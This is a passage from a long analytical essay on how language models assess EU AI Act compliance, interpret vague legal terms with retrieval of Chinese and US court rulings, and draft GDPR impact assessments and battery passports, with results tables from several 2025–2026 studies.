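| "Rigorous but fair", no article text | +0.583 | 0.654 | 0.752 | 0.717 |

The harsh instruction removed most of the bias, but the rank correlation fell and the average error grew. A firm that looked only at the average score would miss this. Lowering every score by a similar amount would have left the files in about the same order, so GPT-4o must have marked down some files much more than others, and often not the ones the annotators objected to.

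Removing the text of the article hurt GPT-4o's performance more. The model then had to rely on what it had learned about the Act in training, and its kappa fell almost to o3 mini's level. Having the text helps a model judge a file, but even with it GPT-4o's ratings were nearly half a point too lenient.

### What happens when a firm changes model

Suppose the company with the job-application software sends each new version's file to a language model and treats a score of 4, "high probability of compliance", as a pass. It then switches from Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3 mini, perhaps because o3 mini is cheaper. The two models' biases differ by 0.742 + 0.225 = 0.967, so the average file gains almost a full point, enough to turn a typical 3 into a 4.

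The published figures also allow an estimate of how many verdicts would change with the choice of model. Again counting scores of 4 and 5 as compliant, Marino and colleagues calculated an F1 score of 0.736 for o3 mini. Combined with the error rates in the first table, this implies that the median annotator passed about 47 of the 120 files and o3 mini about 78. At least 31 of o3 mini's passes would then be files that the median annotator failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 12 files above the median, so it can have passed at most 12 that the median annotator failed. Switching from Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3 mini would therefore turn at least 19 files, or about one in six, from a fail into a pass.

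In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) explain why errors in this direction are especially serious. If a tool wrongly finds a system compliant, nobody makes the necessary repairs, and the provider may face penalties while the system harms the people the law was meant to protect. The opposite error leads to unnecessary repairs, which is usually less serious. On that view, o3 mini would be the worst choice of the ten and Gemini 2.5 Pro probably the best, even though Gemini's average bias is larger than GPT-5's.

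A firm that knew how lenient its model was could compensate, for instance by requiring a score of 5. But to measure that leniency, it would need files that lawyers had already scored, and a firm that uses a language model to save money on lawyers is unlikely to have them.

Most public compliance checkers don't yet work this way. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 of them and found that only two used AI. Eight were questionnaires, which mostly sorted a system into a risk category. They covered duties such as robustness and cybersecurity less consistently, and their reports often used conditional language. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on them may create a "false sense of compliance". I expect that risk to grow with a language model, because a score of 4 out of 5 for Article 15 looks like a judgment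 on whether the system meets the requirement, which the questionnaires mostly don't give.

The ten models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since replaced them. Newer models may lean differently, but evidence from another task suggests that the differences between models have not disappeared. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, 600 answers to difficult exam questions along with the correct answers, and asked which answers were right. The models were 96.5 per cent accurate on average, but they differed in leniency. Switching models changed the share of mistakes that came from accepting a wrong answer by up to 56.1 percentage points. Those shares are unstable because a typical run had only about 20 mistakes, and the task had correct answers, unlike a vague standard.

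### What agreement with the median leaves out

Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa of 0.863 and the annotators' alpha of 0.651 measure different things, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the model agreed with the lawyers better than they agreed with each other. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) explains, about a similar result, that combining several people's ratings removes some of their individual noise, which makes the combined rating easier to match than any one person's.

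A simple calculation gives a fairer comparison. Assume that 65 per cent of the variation in each annotator's scores reflects a judgment they all share and the rest is independent noise. Two annotators would then agree at about 0.65. A fourth annotator of the same quality, compared with the average of the other three, would reach

$$\kappa_q = \frac{2 \times 0.65}{1 + (0.65 + 0.35/3)} \approx 0.74$$

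Five of the ten models beat that figure, Gemini 2.5 Pro by a clear margin. So the best models seem closer to the middle of this panel than another lawyer would be.

Marino and colleagues tested this more directly by asking whether a model could replace an individual annotator. On 60 files, they removed one annotator at a time and checked whether the model or the removed annotator agreed more closely with the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the test for all three annotators, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed it for two. The other seven models passed it for none.

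Both measures reward a model for staying close to the middle of the annotators' scores. On the credit-scoring file with scores of 1, 5 and 5, the median is 5. A model that also gives a 5 counts as exactly right, and the score of 1 has no effect on the result. In the replacement test, the annotator who gave the 1 would do worse than any model that gave the file a 2 or more. If that annotator had noticed something a court would care about, the benchmark would penalise a model for noticing it too.

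*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from Thailand. Three bar examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 exam essays under an official grading regulation. The regulation made clear how to grade ten of the essays, and on those the examiners agreed with one another about as well as the models did. The other five answered a question for which the regulation did not specify how to grade an essay that reached the correct result without citing the decisive section of the law. On these, two examiners gave scores of 6 to 8 out of 10 and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, and none consistently scored in the minority's.

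That result rests on a handful of answers to a single question, which is too little evidence to conclude that models always side with the majority. But it shows a risk of picking the model that agrees best with a panel. Where the rule doesn't give an answer, this method selects a model that shares the majority's reading, and the high agreement then makes it look as if there were only one reading.

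### Planted violations and borderline files

A file with a planted violation may also be easier to judge than a real one. The annotators gave 111 scores of 5 and 43 scores of 4, and each of the eight uses received 13 to 15 of the 5s. If the researchers spread the compliant third of the files evenly, each use had five compliant files, which received 15 scores in total. The totals fit a pattern in which annotators gave a 5 to nearly every file without a planted violation and spread the rest over the lower scores, though they don't prove it. A real provider's documentation is unlikely to be so clearly compliant or non-compliant.

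Kappa is higher when the files differ more from one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the median on 72 files, missed by one point on 41 and by two points on seven, which gives an average squared difference of 0.575. If it made errors of the same size on files whose scores were spread evenly over 2, 3 and 4, the squared difference expected by chance would be about 1.33, and kappa would be 1 − 0.575/1.33, or about 0.57. Kappa would be lower because the files were harder to tell apart, not because the model was worse at judging them. The lower figure is probably more relevant to a firm whose product is neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

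Marino and colleagues accept several of these limits. They call the benchmark a starting point for tracking progress, not evidence that models are ready for legal practice. They invite companies to publish anonymised real files, and want future tests to give models the harmonised standards once these exist. They also note that real assessments involve long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators, whereas the models got one file and one chance to answer. Developers might learn to rewrite their documentation until a model approves it, without improving the system it describes.

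Marino and colleagues' reply on subjectivity is less satisfying. They used a five-point scale because compliance is often a matter of degree, and took the median of three scores to reduce the variation between annotators. This makes the benchmark more stable, but it can't make the median legally correct, because none of the six annotators had the authority to decide what the Act means, and a regulator or court might side with the strictest of them. Marino and colleagues describe the data as a snapshot of how people assessed compliance in September 2025, which seems right.

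In *The Measurement Gap in the Automation of EU Law*, Finck (2026) argues more broadly that no existing benchmark tests doctrinal reasoning, the interpretive core of legal work, and that most measure supporting tasks like those paralegals do. AIReg-Bench comes closer to testing doctrinal reasoning than a quiz about the Act would, since it asks for a judgment on facts and a written justification. But its headline results use only the scores, and a model could reach the panel's score through reasoning no lawyer would accept.

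### The reasons behind the scores

The published reasons for one traffic-safety file's score contain much that the score alone doesn't show. The file describes a fictional system, SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, that predicts road hazards in a city. Its developers trained it mostly on data from wealthy central districts. Outlying neighbourhoods had about 35 per cent of the road network but supplied less than 12 per cent of the incident reports. In tests, the system's risk scores for incidents in under-sampled areas were 17 per cent lower on average. The provider reweighted the data, tried and failed to generate artificial data, and finally warned users that the system might underestimate hazards in those neighbourhoods.

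The question under Article 10 is whether such data are sufficiently representative and whether the provider did enough about the bias. The annotators gave scores of 2, 3 and 3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3:

- The annotator who gave a 2 thought it unreasonable to treat central districts as a stand-in for areas known to be different. This annotator stopped short of a 1 because Article 10 has few "brightline requirements", which left the minimum unclear.
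- One of those who gave a 3 complained that the file did not report what effect the corrective measures had.
- The other found that the provider had documented its data properly, but that a warning to users was not enough.
- Gemini divided the article in two. It found that the provider had met the procedural duties to identify and document the gaps, but had not solved the underlying problem. It added that narrowing the intended use and issuing warnings "may not be considered sufficient mitigation".

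Gemini's reading is similar to the human ones and closest to the last annotator's. All four identified the same weakness but differed over whether fixing it required better data, proof that the correction worked, or something stronger than a warning. A provider trying to improve the file would need to know which, but could not learn this from the score of 3. The scale is also ambiguous, since a "moderate probability of compliance" might mean that the system partly complies or that the reader cannot predict what an authority would decide.

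Marino and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize the most frequent and serious shortcomings that the annotators' comments raised under each article. The summary partly reflects which violations GPT-4.1 mini had planted. On Article 14, the annotators often objected to missing stop buttons, which the Act mentions. On Article 12, they objected that systems did not log their intermediate decision steps. That article requires logs that make a system traceable to a degree "appropriate" to its purpose. It does not mention intermediate steps, but the annotators apparently decided that the requirement included them.

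Gemini's summary for Article 15 is the most surprising. It says the annotators mainly criticised providers for lacking continuous monitoring, technical fallbacks and protection against ongoing threats. It does not list accuracy that was too low or performance that dropped too much. The annotators seem to have read "appropriate" mostly as requiring certain safeguards, which a reader can check for in a document, and much less as limiting how many errors are acceptable. If so, a model can match them closely on Article 15 without assessing whether 86 per cent is enough.

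## Retrieving the law: EU AI Act assistants and Chinese court rulings

A firm that distrusts a model's default reading can give the model more legal sources, as many compliance products do through retrieval grounding. In tests by Marino and colleagues, GPT-4o did better when it had the text of the article. A lawyer would also look for guidance, technical standards and rulings, any of which might contain the threshold that the article lacks. Whether retrieval settles a vague term therefore depends largely on what others have already written about it.

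The EU AI Act and Chinese criminal law lie near opposite ends of that range. No court has ruled on "appropriate" robustness, and the European Commission acknowledged the delay of "standards and other support tools" when it proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Chinese courts have published thousands of judgments that apply vague terms such as "dwelling" in the law on theft.

### A contest between AI Act assistants

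Between May and August 2026, regenold, a German regulatory-affairs company, tested how well AI assistants answer questions about the AI Act. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes the contest and its results. The company funded the whole project and employs all three authors, so it has some interest in their conclusion that buyers should demand evaluations of this kind, but it has published the benchmark and scoring code so others can check the work.

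The organisers approached about 50 companies, university laboratories and individuals, and five of them entered purpose-built assistants. The organisers compared these with three off-the-shelf baselines: OpenAI's gpt-5.5 with web search, an unnamed 2025 model with built-in search, and gpt-5.5 with basic retrieval, in which standard software retrieved the five passages of the Act closest to the question.

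Every assistant answered 110 open-ended questions. Experts wrote most of them. A small model drafted some from random passages of the Act, and an expert revised or discarded each draft. Each question had up to five points that a correct answer had to contain, and 98 also had a list of provisions the answer should cite. Another OpenAI model, gpt-5.4, decided whether each point was present. A person who reviewed 50 of its decisions agreed with all of them.

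In "hard mode", the question came at the end of a long prepared conversation. After the assistant answered, a simulated user objected that the answer might contain hallucinations and asked again, and only the second answer counted.

The overall score is the geometric mean of eight measures of correctness, citation, brevity, tone and speed, so a very low result on one measure pulls the score down. The first column below shows this score calculated from the published averages for the eight measures in easy mode. An answer is "fully correct" if it contains every required point.

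| Assistant | Overall, easy mode | Fully correct, easy mode | Fully correct, hard mode | Expected provisions cited exactly, easy mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | 92 | 89.1% | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Ansvar AI | 87 | 90.3% | 87.0% | 95.7% |
| gpt-5.5 with retrieval (baseline) | 84 | 89.4% | 89.1% | 90.5% |
| gpt-5.5 with web search (baseline) | 83 | 89.1% | 84.8% | 89.7% |
| Antifragile AI | 76 | 81.2% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
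| Unnamed search model (baseline) | 71 | 70.9% | 76.7% | 53.6% |
| Anonymous company | 65 | 80.6% | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| Anonymous university laboratory | 61 | 62.7% | 61.8% | 66.0% |

Only Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat all three baselines overall in both modes. Nearly all of their lead over gpt-5.5 with retrieval came from shorter answers and fewer surplus citations. The three systems were within about one question of one another on full correctness in easy mode, and the baseline was slightly ahead in hard mode. Fewer surplus citations help a person who has to check them, but a firm that mainly wanted correct answers would have gained little by buying either winner instead of connecting gpt-5.5 to the text of the Act. It would have done worse with any of the other three entrants.

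The simulated objection did less damage than the organisers had expected. The unnamed search model gained almost six points on full correctness, apparently because its first answers were poor and the objection made it try again. The simulated user never proposed a different answer, so the result is weak evidence of how an assistant responds to someone who argues for a particular reading of a vague term.

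All three baselines could look things up, so the contest doesn't show how much retrieval contributed. Virgolin and colleagues cite a study by Tsalera, Pagiatakis and Papadakis (2026) that tested models with and without retrieval on 100 multiple-choice questions about the Act. Such questions suit what the Act has settled better than what it leaves open, because each one needs an option that the examiner can mark as correct.

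### Questions that the text answers

Most of the questions in regenold's contest seem to have an answer in the Act. Virgolin and colleagues print 20 of the 110 questions, most of them chosen because the assistants often got them wrong. One asks how the Act defines "risk", another what Annex X is for, and another whether a provider that discovers a risk must correct it, investigate it or do both. None of the 20 asks whether a level of accuracy, robustness or oversight is appropriate. The best results in the table are therefore evidence that assistants can find and combine provisions, but hardly evidence of how they interpret vague standards.

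Two of the printed questions do come close to a vague standard, and the assistants failed them more often than any others. The first asks whether a system with a use listed in Annex III is high-risk if it only removes duplicates, and the second asks the same about a system that only detects patterns in past decisions. A system with a listed use can fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no "significant" risk of harm, for example because it performs only a "narrow" procedural task, unless it profiles people. Most assistants hedged, and Pharos Labs' began with "Not necessarily". The scoring instructions required a clear "no" and a failing grade for "Not necessarily", so 45 of 48 judgments on the first question and 43 of 48 on the second were failures.

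"Not necessarily" looks like the better answer. The prepared conversation that regenold used in hard mode even mentions the exception for profiling. But a recital of the Act gives duplicate detection as an example of a narrow task, so "no" would usually be right for the first question. Virgolin and colleagues accept that these failures may partly reflect the annotator's preference for a decisive answer. Still, a developer who tuned an assistant to this benchmark would teach it to stop hedging where the Act requires a judgment.

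Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, offer a more direct comparison between what the Act defines and what it doesn't. They had a language model write 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each meant to fit one of four risk classes. A retrieval system built on mistral-small3.2, a medium-sized model, then found relevant articles of the Act and assigned each description a class. The table gives the system's results.

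| Risk class | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| High-risk | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Limited | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Minimal | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

Articles 5 and 6 of the Act define the prohibited and high-risk classes in some detail, but the Act has no comparable definition of the other two. The system recognised only 29 per cent of the minimal-risk descriptions. Davvetas and colleagues conclude that the retrieved articles didn't contain enough information to identify these two classes. The retrieval method may have added to the problem. A similarity search returns the closest passages even if none applies, so the model always received some regulatory text when deciding whether an AI system was regulated.

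Which answers counted as correct also depended on how the researchers read the Act. They defined limited risk partly by Article 10, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems. Although scores were high for the prohibited class, it too has borderline cases. The Act bans certain "subliminal" techniques, and one of the generated systems shows "barely perceptible visual prompts" to sell more subscriptions. Davvetas and colleagues point out that the Act does not make clear where subliminal influence begins.

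### Better retrieval under a new law

A search tool specialised in law made a model slightly less accurate on the AI Act, which suggests that poor search may not be the main obstacle. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 600 short scenarios involving the AI Act and 628 involving the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The model had to decide whether each scenario was permitted or prohibited, or whether the law did not apply. Without retrieval, it was right on 71.2 per cent of the AI Act scenarios. Keyword search raised this to 74.3 per cent, but using LegalBERT, a language model trained on legal text, as the search tool lowered it to 69.7 per cent. On the GDPR, all three results were between 91 and 93 per cent.

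Li and colleagues suggest that LegalBERT performed worse because its training texts were older than the AI Act. The result shows that a product claiming to specialise in law won't necessarily give better answers about a new statute. But the gap between the two search methods amounts to about 28 scenarios for one small 2024 model, which is too little evidence to conclude that legal search tools are useless.

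A much larger improvement came from Li and colleagues' method, ContextLens, which raised accuracy to 88.1 per cent. They asked GPT-4o-mini a series of factual and legal questions about each AI Act scenario, such as what kind of organisation was involved and whether the system belonged to a listed category. Fixed rules, rather than the model, then turned the answers into a verdict. People had worked out in advance which questions mattered and what followed from each answer, so their reading replaced part of the model's default reading.

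The method also revealed that the scenarios often leave out relevant facts, which more legal text cannot supply. GPT-4o-mini marked at least one relevant fact as unknown in 99 per cent of the GDPR scenarios and all of the AI Act scenarios, with an average of more than five unknown facts per scenario. Li and colleagues give the example of a person who agrees to ChatGPT's terms. Most models would call the consent valid, but in the EU it would not be if the person were a child under 13. A good search will find the GDPR's rule about children, but the person's age has to come from another source.

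A careful assistant would stop and indicate that something is missing. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of fire-safety regulations, found that better retrieval substantially improved answers when the right provisions were available. When part of the relevant law was missing from the prompt, models frequently gave an unsupported answer instead of declining. Those provisions did exist, but the missing threshold for "appropriate robustness" may not exist anywhere. That case is harder, and models that often fail to decline in the easier one probably won't do so reliably here.

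According to *AI-Voyager* (2026), commercial legal research tools still produce answers that their sources do not support, and a diligent user can catch such errors by opening the source. Errors can be harder to catch when the standard is vague, because a citation may be accurate without supporting the assistant's reading of the standard. For example, an assistant might cite Article 15 for the view that a loss of five percentage points in accuracy is appropriate. Article 15 establishes the duty but does not support the five-point figure.

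### Adding rulings to the prompt

When courts have applied a term many times, there is far more to retrieve. In an early test with a large language model, *Explaining Legal Concepts with Augmented Large Language Models (GPT-4)*, Savelka, Ashley and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to explain how courts had understood 42 terms from United States statutes, such as "navigation equipment" on ships. They compared explanations GPT-4 wrote from the statute alone with those it wrote when also given sentences from court decisions that legal annotators had already marked as highly useful for interpreting the term.

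Without the decisions, GPT-4 produced explanations that looked good but were unreliable. In its one-sentence explanation of "navigation equipment", it wrote that courts had generally read the term broadly, but in its longer explanation it wrote that the term had "not been extensively litigated". Most of the cases it cited existed, but it often made up their contents. When the prompt included the decisions, the two legal scholars who compared the explanations found no invented or misdescribed cases. They never preferred the version without decisions for factual accuracy.

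The scholars were co-authors of the study, although they did not know which system had written which explanation. The test also gave the model hand-picked sentences, so it shows what retrieval can do when the search has gone well. GPT-4 described its sources faithfully, but some were still misleading because they had little or no authority over the question. One explanation relied on a dissenting opinion, and another on an old decision that a court had since overturned. Others drew on state cases although the term came from a federal statute, or on decisions about the same word in a different law.

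In *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed the human annotators from this process. Their system, ATRIE, interprets vague concepts in Chinese law, and they tested it on 16. One was "dwelling", which matters because courts usually punish theft from a dwelling more severely than ordinary theft.

The system starts with a database of judgments from 1985 to 2021, taken from the official website of China's Supreme People's Court. It selects judgments that cite the relevant article and contain the exact word in the court's reasoning section. Luo and colleagues chose exact matching over similarity search because legal terms rarely vary in wording.

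Most of these judgments only mention the concept, for instance by stating that the defendant entered a dwelling. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, reads each one, keeps those that explain why the concept does or doesn't apply, and copies out the explanation. For a typical concept, it went through about 13,000 judgments and kept 332. In one of those it kept, thieves had entered a staff dormitory that a restaurant rented. The court found that the dormitory was fairly isolated from the outside but lacked the features of household life, so it was not a dwelling. In another, a shop was connected to its owner's living quarters, and the court treated it as a dwelling once it had closed for the day, because it then became part of the home.

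Finally, the model turns the extracted reasons into an interpretation with a fixed three-part format. The first part explains the concept's basic meaning and the conditions for applying it. The second gives examples from cases where the concept applied and cases where it did not, and the third lists what a judge may weigh when the facts are unusual. The researchers used about 165 judgments per concept to produce the interpretations and kept the rest for testing.

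### Do the summaries help to predict courts?

To test an interpretation, Luo and colleagues gave it to a model with the facts of a case that had not been used to produce it, and asked whether the concept applied. They compared the model's answer with the court's decision, which Qwen2.5-72B had extracted from the judgment. A manual check of 200 extractions found that 98 per cent were correct. Court decisions are a firmer basis for scoring a model than the AIReg-Bench annotations, because courts have the authority that the annotators lacked.

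The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-72B on about 2,650 cases. Macro-F1 scores each kind of case separately and averages the scores, so the more common kind cannot dominate the result.

| What the model received besides the article and the facts | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Share of cases where it applied the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.4% | 61.4 | 86% |
| Official interpretation by the Supreme People's Court | 72.1% | 66.5 | 76% |
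| Interpretation by legal professionals | 72.1% | 65.3 | – |
| Interpretation by the model, without rulings | 72.4% | 67.2 | 75% |
| ATRIE's interpretation, based on rulings | 75.0% | 70.9 | 73% |

The courts had applied the concept in about two thirds of the cases, so always answering "yes" would have been right about 67 per cent of the time, which makes 75 per cent a modest result. The effect of the rulings is clearer in the last column. By default the model applied these concepts much too often, in 86 per cent of cases, and the summary of rulings brought it closer to the courts' practice than anything else did. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and a newer model might start from a better default and gain less.

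The official interpretations were less useful than the summaries, although they come from China's highest court. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the brevity of the interpretations, which gives a model little guidance on particular facts.

Much of the benefit came from the examples. When the researchers deleted them from the interpretations, macro-F1 fell from 70.9 to 67.4. Deleting the part on judicial discretion lowered it only to 70.7. That part may still be useful to a judge, since it lists things to weigh and isn't meant to predict the outcome. But a developer who improved the system only by its test score would remove the discretion part first.

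Two legal experts also rated the interpretations from 1 to 10. For accuracy, ATRIE's interpretations averaged 7.18, compared with 7.68 for those by legal professionals and 7.03 for those the model wrote without rulings. ATRIE's scored higher than the professionals' on comprehensiveness (7.15 to 6.12) and readability (7.18 to 6.26), which put them slightly ahead overall, but this lead means little because the two experts' ratings correlated at only 0.42. ATRIE was clearly cheaper, at about $1.50 per concept, whereas a legal expert charged $20, worked for two hours and analysed fewer than 50 cases.

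### Importing a reading and supplying one

In both settings, retrieval could only supply a reading that somebody had already given. Article 359 of China's Criminal Law, for example, increases the sentence for promoting prostitution in "serious circumstances". When Qwen2.5-72B interpreted the phrase without court rulings, it named the right official document but described its content loosely, as covering cases with many people or grave consequences. With the rulings, it gave the document's thresholds, including ten or more people and illegal profits of at least 50,000 yuan. The Supreme People's Court and China's top prosecution office had already turned much of the vague term into a rule, and retrieval brought that rule into the answer.

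The number of useful court explanations varies widely among the American terms. The collection that Savelka and colleagues used contained 402 highly useful sentences from court decisions for "fermented liquor" and none for "leadership role in an organization". However good its search is, a system that retrieves rulings has nothing of that quality to add for the second term. The same is currently true for "appropriate robustness".

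Past rulings can still help with a case that no court has decided. Luo and colleagues ask whether a tent or a motorhome is a dwelling. Even if no judgment mentions a motorhome, the rulings on dormitories and shops supply two tests, household life and separation from the outside world, and a family's motorhome seems to pass both. A model that applies those tests extends the courts' reading to new facts, as a lawyer would. The cases held back for ATRIE's evaluation required this, and the model got a quarter of them wrong. Some of those errors were probably the model's, but others may have come from inconsistent rulings, and the published results don't separate the two.

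When rulings conflict, retrieval returns several readings and someone has to choose between them. Records of each court's rank, and of which decisions remain good law, would resolve some conflicts and would have caught the overturned case in the study by Savelka and colleagues. They can't resolve a disagreement between two courts of equal rank. An accurate answer would then report the disagreement, but a system designed to summarise will tend to obscure it. Savelka and colleagues told GPT-4 to summarise "the overall patterns" in the case law. If courts read a term narrowly in 40 judgments and broadly in three, the overall pattern is the narrow reading, although the three may include the most carefully reasoned judgment or the most recent one.

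A summary can also misstate rulings that don't conflict. ATRIE's interpretation of "serious circumstances" lists profits below 50,000 yuan among the signs that the phrase does not apply. But in its first example, a court considered a couple's case serious although they made only about 1,000 yuan, because they had let others use their guesthouse for prostitution more than 100 times. Meeting any one of the official thresholds is enough, so a reader who relied only on the list would get the law wrong.

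*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) explains that an answer can also match the retrieved text perfectly and still be wrong about the law on the date in question. The regenold contest used the law as it stood on 1 May 2026. An assistant that retrieves only the original Act would do well in the contest but would wrongly tell the company with the job-application software that its duties began in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus has moved them to December 2027.

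### Guidance, and who chooses the sources

A similarity search ranks passages by how closely they match the question, not by their legal force. An informal explanation of Article 15, written in the same plain language as the user's question, may therefore rank above anything binding. Austria's telecommunications regulator, RTR, runs a public chatbot that retrieves material on the AI Act. Its *AI Act Chatbot* documentation rightly describes the answers as initial assistance without legal consequences. But a small company could easily mistake an answer on a regulator's website for the regulator's position, even though the answer is generated by a language model, Mistral Small 3, that has no authority to decide that position.

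Even specialists can overestimate a source's status. Li and colleagues based their AI Act questions on what they call the "official" compliance checker. Future of Life Institute's *How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?* (2025) makes clear that the checker comes from a private non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Nothing suggests the checker is unreliable, and much of it follows the Act's wording. But where the Act is unclear, the checker has to rely on some reading, and a tool built on it will pass that reading on to users who may believe it is the EU's.

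Li and colleagues also had to take a position on a disputed point of law. Article 6 of the GDPR lists the general grounds for processing personal data, while Articles 8 and 9 set special conditions for children and for sensitive data such as health records. Some scholars hold that a company must satisfy both the general and the special provisions. Li and colleagues let the special provisions override the general ones and explain why. A user who sees only the verdict would not know that they had made this choice.

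Their rules for the GDPR also return "prohibited" whenever the model can't confirm a ground for permitting something. They argue that wrongly permitting a violation does more damage than wrongly flagging lawful conduct, and they want a person to review such cases. Treating doubt this way is a sensible choice for a compliance tool, but it affects the results. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 80.9 to 83.2 per cent when they left out the scenarios in which the model had found no ground either way.

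Whoever chooses the mix of rulings a model draws on influences how readily it applies a criminal-law term to a defendant, even when every ruling is genuine. Among the Chinese judgments that explained a concept, those applying it outnumbered those rejecting it by more than ten to one. Luo and colleagues suspect this is because prosecutors take only well-supported cases to court, and they note that China publishes only a small portion of its judgments. They discarded many of the judgments that applied the concept so that the model would draw on both sides, which slightly improved its predictions. However, the ratio in the test cases was only two to one, so the best mix for everyday court work could be different.

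Companies can also add their own sources. *Let's have a Chat with the EU AI Act* (Kővári, Ghafourian and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that searches public law together with "company-owned standards and guidelines", including rules that a company has written for itself. Its evaluation was still only planned when the paper was written, so there is no evidence yet on how well it keeps the two apart. Combining them makes sense because developers have to follow both. But suppose the company with the job-application software has an internal guideline that accepts any loss of accuracy up to five percentage points, which is exactly what its system loses on misspelt applications. Asked whether that loss is appropriate under the AI Act, the chatbot could retrieve Article 15 and the guideline, cite both correctly, and answer yes on the basis of the company's own threshold.

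## Privacy assessments and battery passports: vague and precise duties compared

Companies also ask language models to write documents that a law requires. The model has to decide what each document should contain, unless the law or the user has already decided. Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026), in *From Regulation to Implementation*, compared two documents that leave the model very different amounts to decide. A data protection impact assessment examines how a planned use of personal data could affect people, and the GDPR describes its contents in four loosely worded points. A battery passport is a digital record of a battery's materials and history, and an industry association has published field-by-field templates for it.

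### What the two laws ask for

An organisation needs an impact assessment before it handles personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. An employer that let software reject job applicants would almost certainly need one. Under Article 35(7) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which is the GDPR's formal title, the assessment must contain at least:

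- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- the measures planned against those risks, including mechanisms "to demonstrate compliance" with the GDPR.

The GDPR prescribes no format for data protection impact assessments, as Rijo (2026) explains in *DPIA*. An organisation that fails to carry out a required assessment risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

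The EU Battery Regulation requires facts about a battery, such as its carbon footprint and hazardous substances. The experiment covered only the passport's material composition section, which has ten required fields, including the concentration of each hazardous substance. The duty to report that concentration works as a rule, whereas "proportionate" is a vague standard.

### How the experiment worked

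Bücheler and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three small models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Every prompt contained either data about an example battery or a description of some data processing. It asked for the document in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information with a field name. The four versions of the prompt differed in how they explained the duty:

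| Version | Impact assessment | Battery passport |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model decides which sections the law requires | The name of the template; the model decides which fields are required |
| Baseline | Article 35(7) and a related recital, word for word, with one field for each of the four points | The text of the Battery Regulation |
| Medium | A plain-language summary of the four points | Rules for extracting the data and a list of mandatory data |
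| High | The four points expanded into 21 required items | Annotated legal text, the full template, background and extraction rules |

Each model answered each prompt 20 times at a temperature of 0.7, which gave 800 outputs in all.

The researchers measured consistency by counting how many of the 20 runs included each field. The paper gives no formula for combining these figures into one score, but an average is the natural reading. If a model always included the purposes, the types of data and the security measures, but gave a retention period in ten runs and the remaining risk in five, its average over the five fields would be (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/5 = 0.75.

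To score completeness, the researchers compared each output with a reference document for the task and calculated how much of the required content it included. Neither score measures whether the content is sound. An assessment that rates every risk as "low" without giving a reason has the same fields as a careful one.

### Quoting the law against listing its contents

The passports were almost perfectly consistent. Of the 19 published scores, 16 were 1.00 and two were 0.96. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.77 with the medium prompt and returned to 1.00 with the high one. The impact assessments varied much more:

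| Model | Low | Baseline (law quoted) | Medium | High (21 items) | Lowest passport score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.82 | – |

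On average, quoting Article 35(7) made drafts no more alike than letting the model decide what the law requires, and it made Claude's drafts slightly less alike. A plain summary of the article's four points helped a little, and the 21 items helped most. Quoting the GDPR therefore seems to have the same limitation as retrieving the text of the AI Act.

The gap between the two documents may not be due only to how vague or precise the laws are, because the tasks also differed. A model writing the passport mostly had to copy supplied data into fields, while the assessment required it to think of risks and measures that the scenario did not list. The passports were also highly consistent when the prompt only named the template, so the supplied data may have determined the fields as much as the law did. The comparison between prompts for the impact assessment is more informative, because the scenario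 and the models stayed the same.

More consistent drafts were not necessarily more complete. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Ministral 8B were among the least consistent models, yet they included the most required content with every prompt. Much of the variation in their drafts was therefore probably in optional extras, or in how they labelled and arranged the material. Qwen2.5 7B was the most consistent model, but its drafts were less complete with less detailed prompts, so it must have repeatedly left out some of the same things. An employer that tested models only for consistency across repeated runs would prefer Qwen.

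All the models always included the risks, the types of data, the groups of people concerned and the technical measures. They often left out other required contents:

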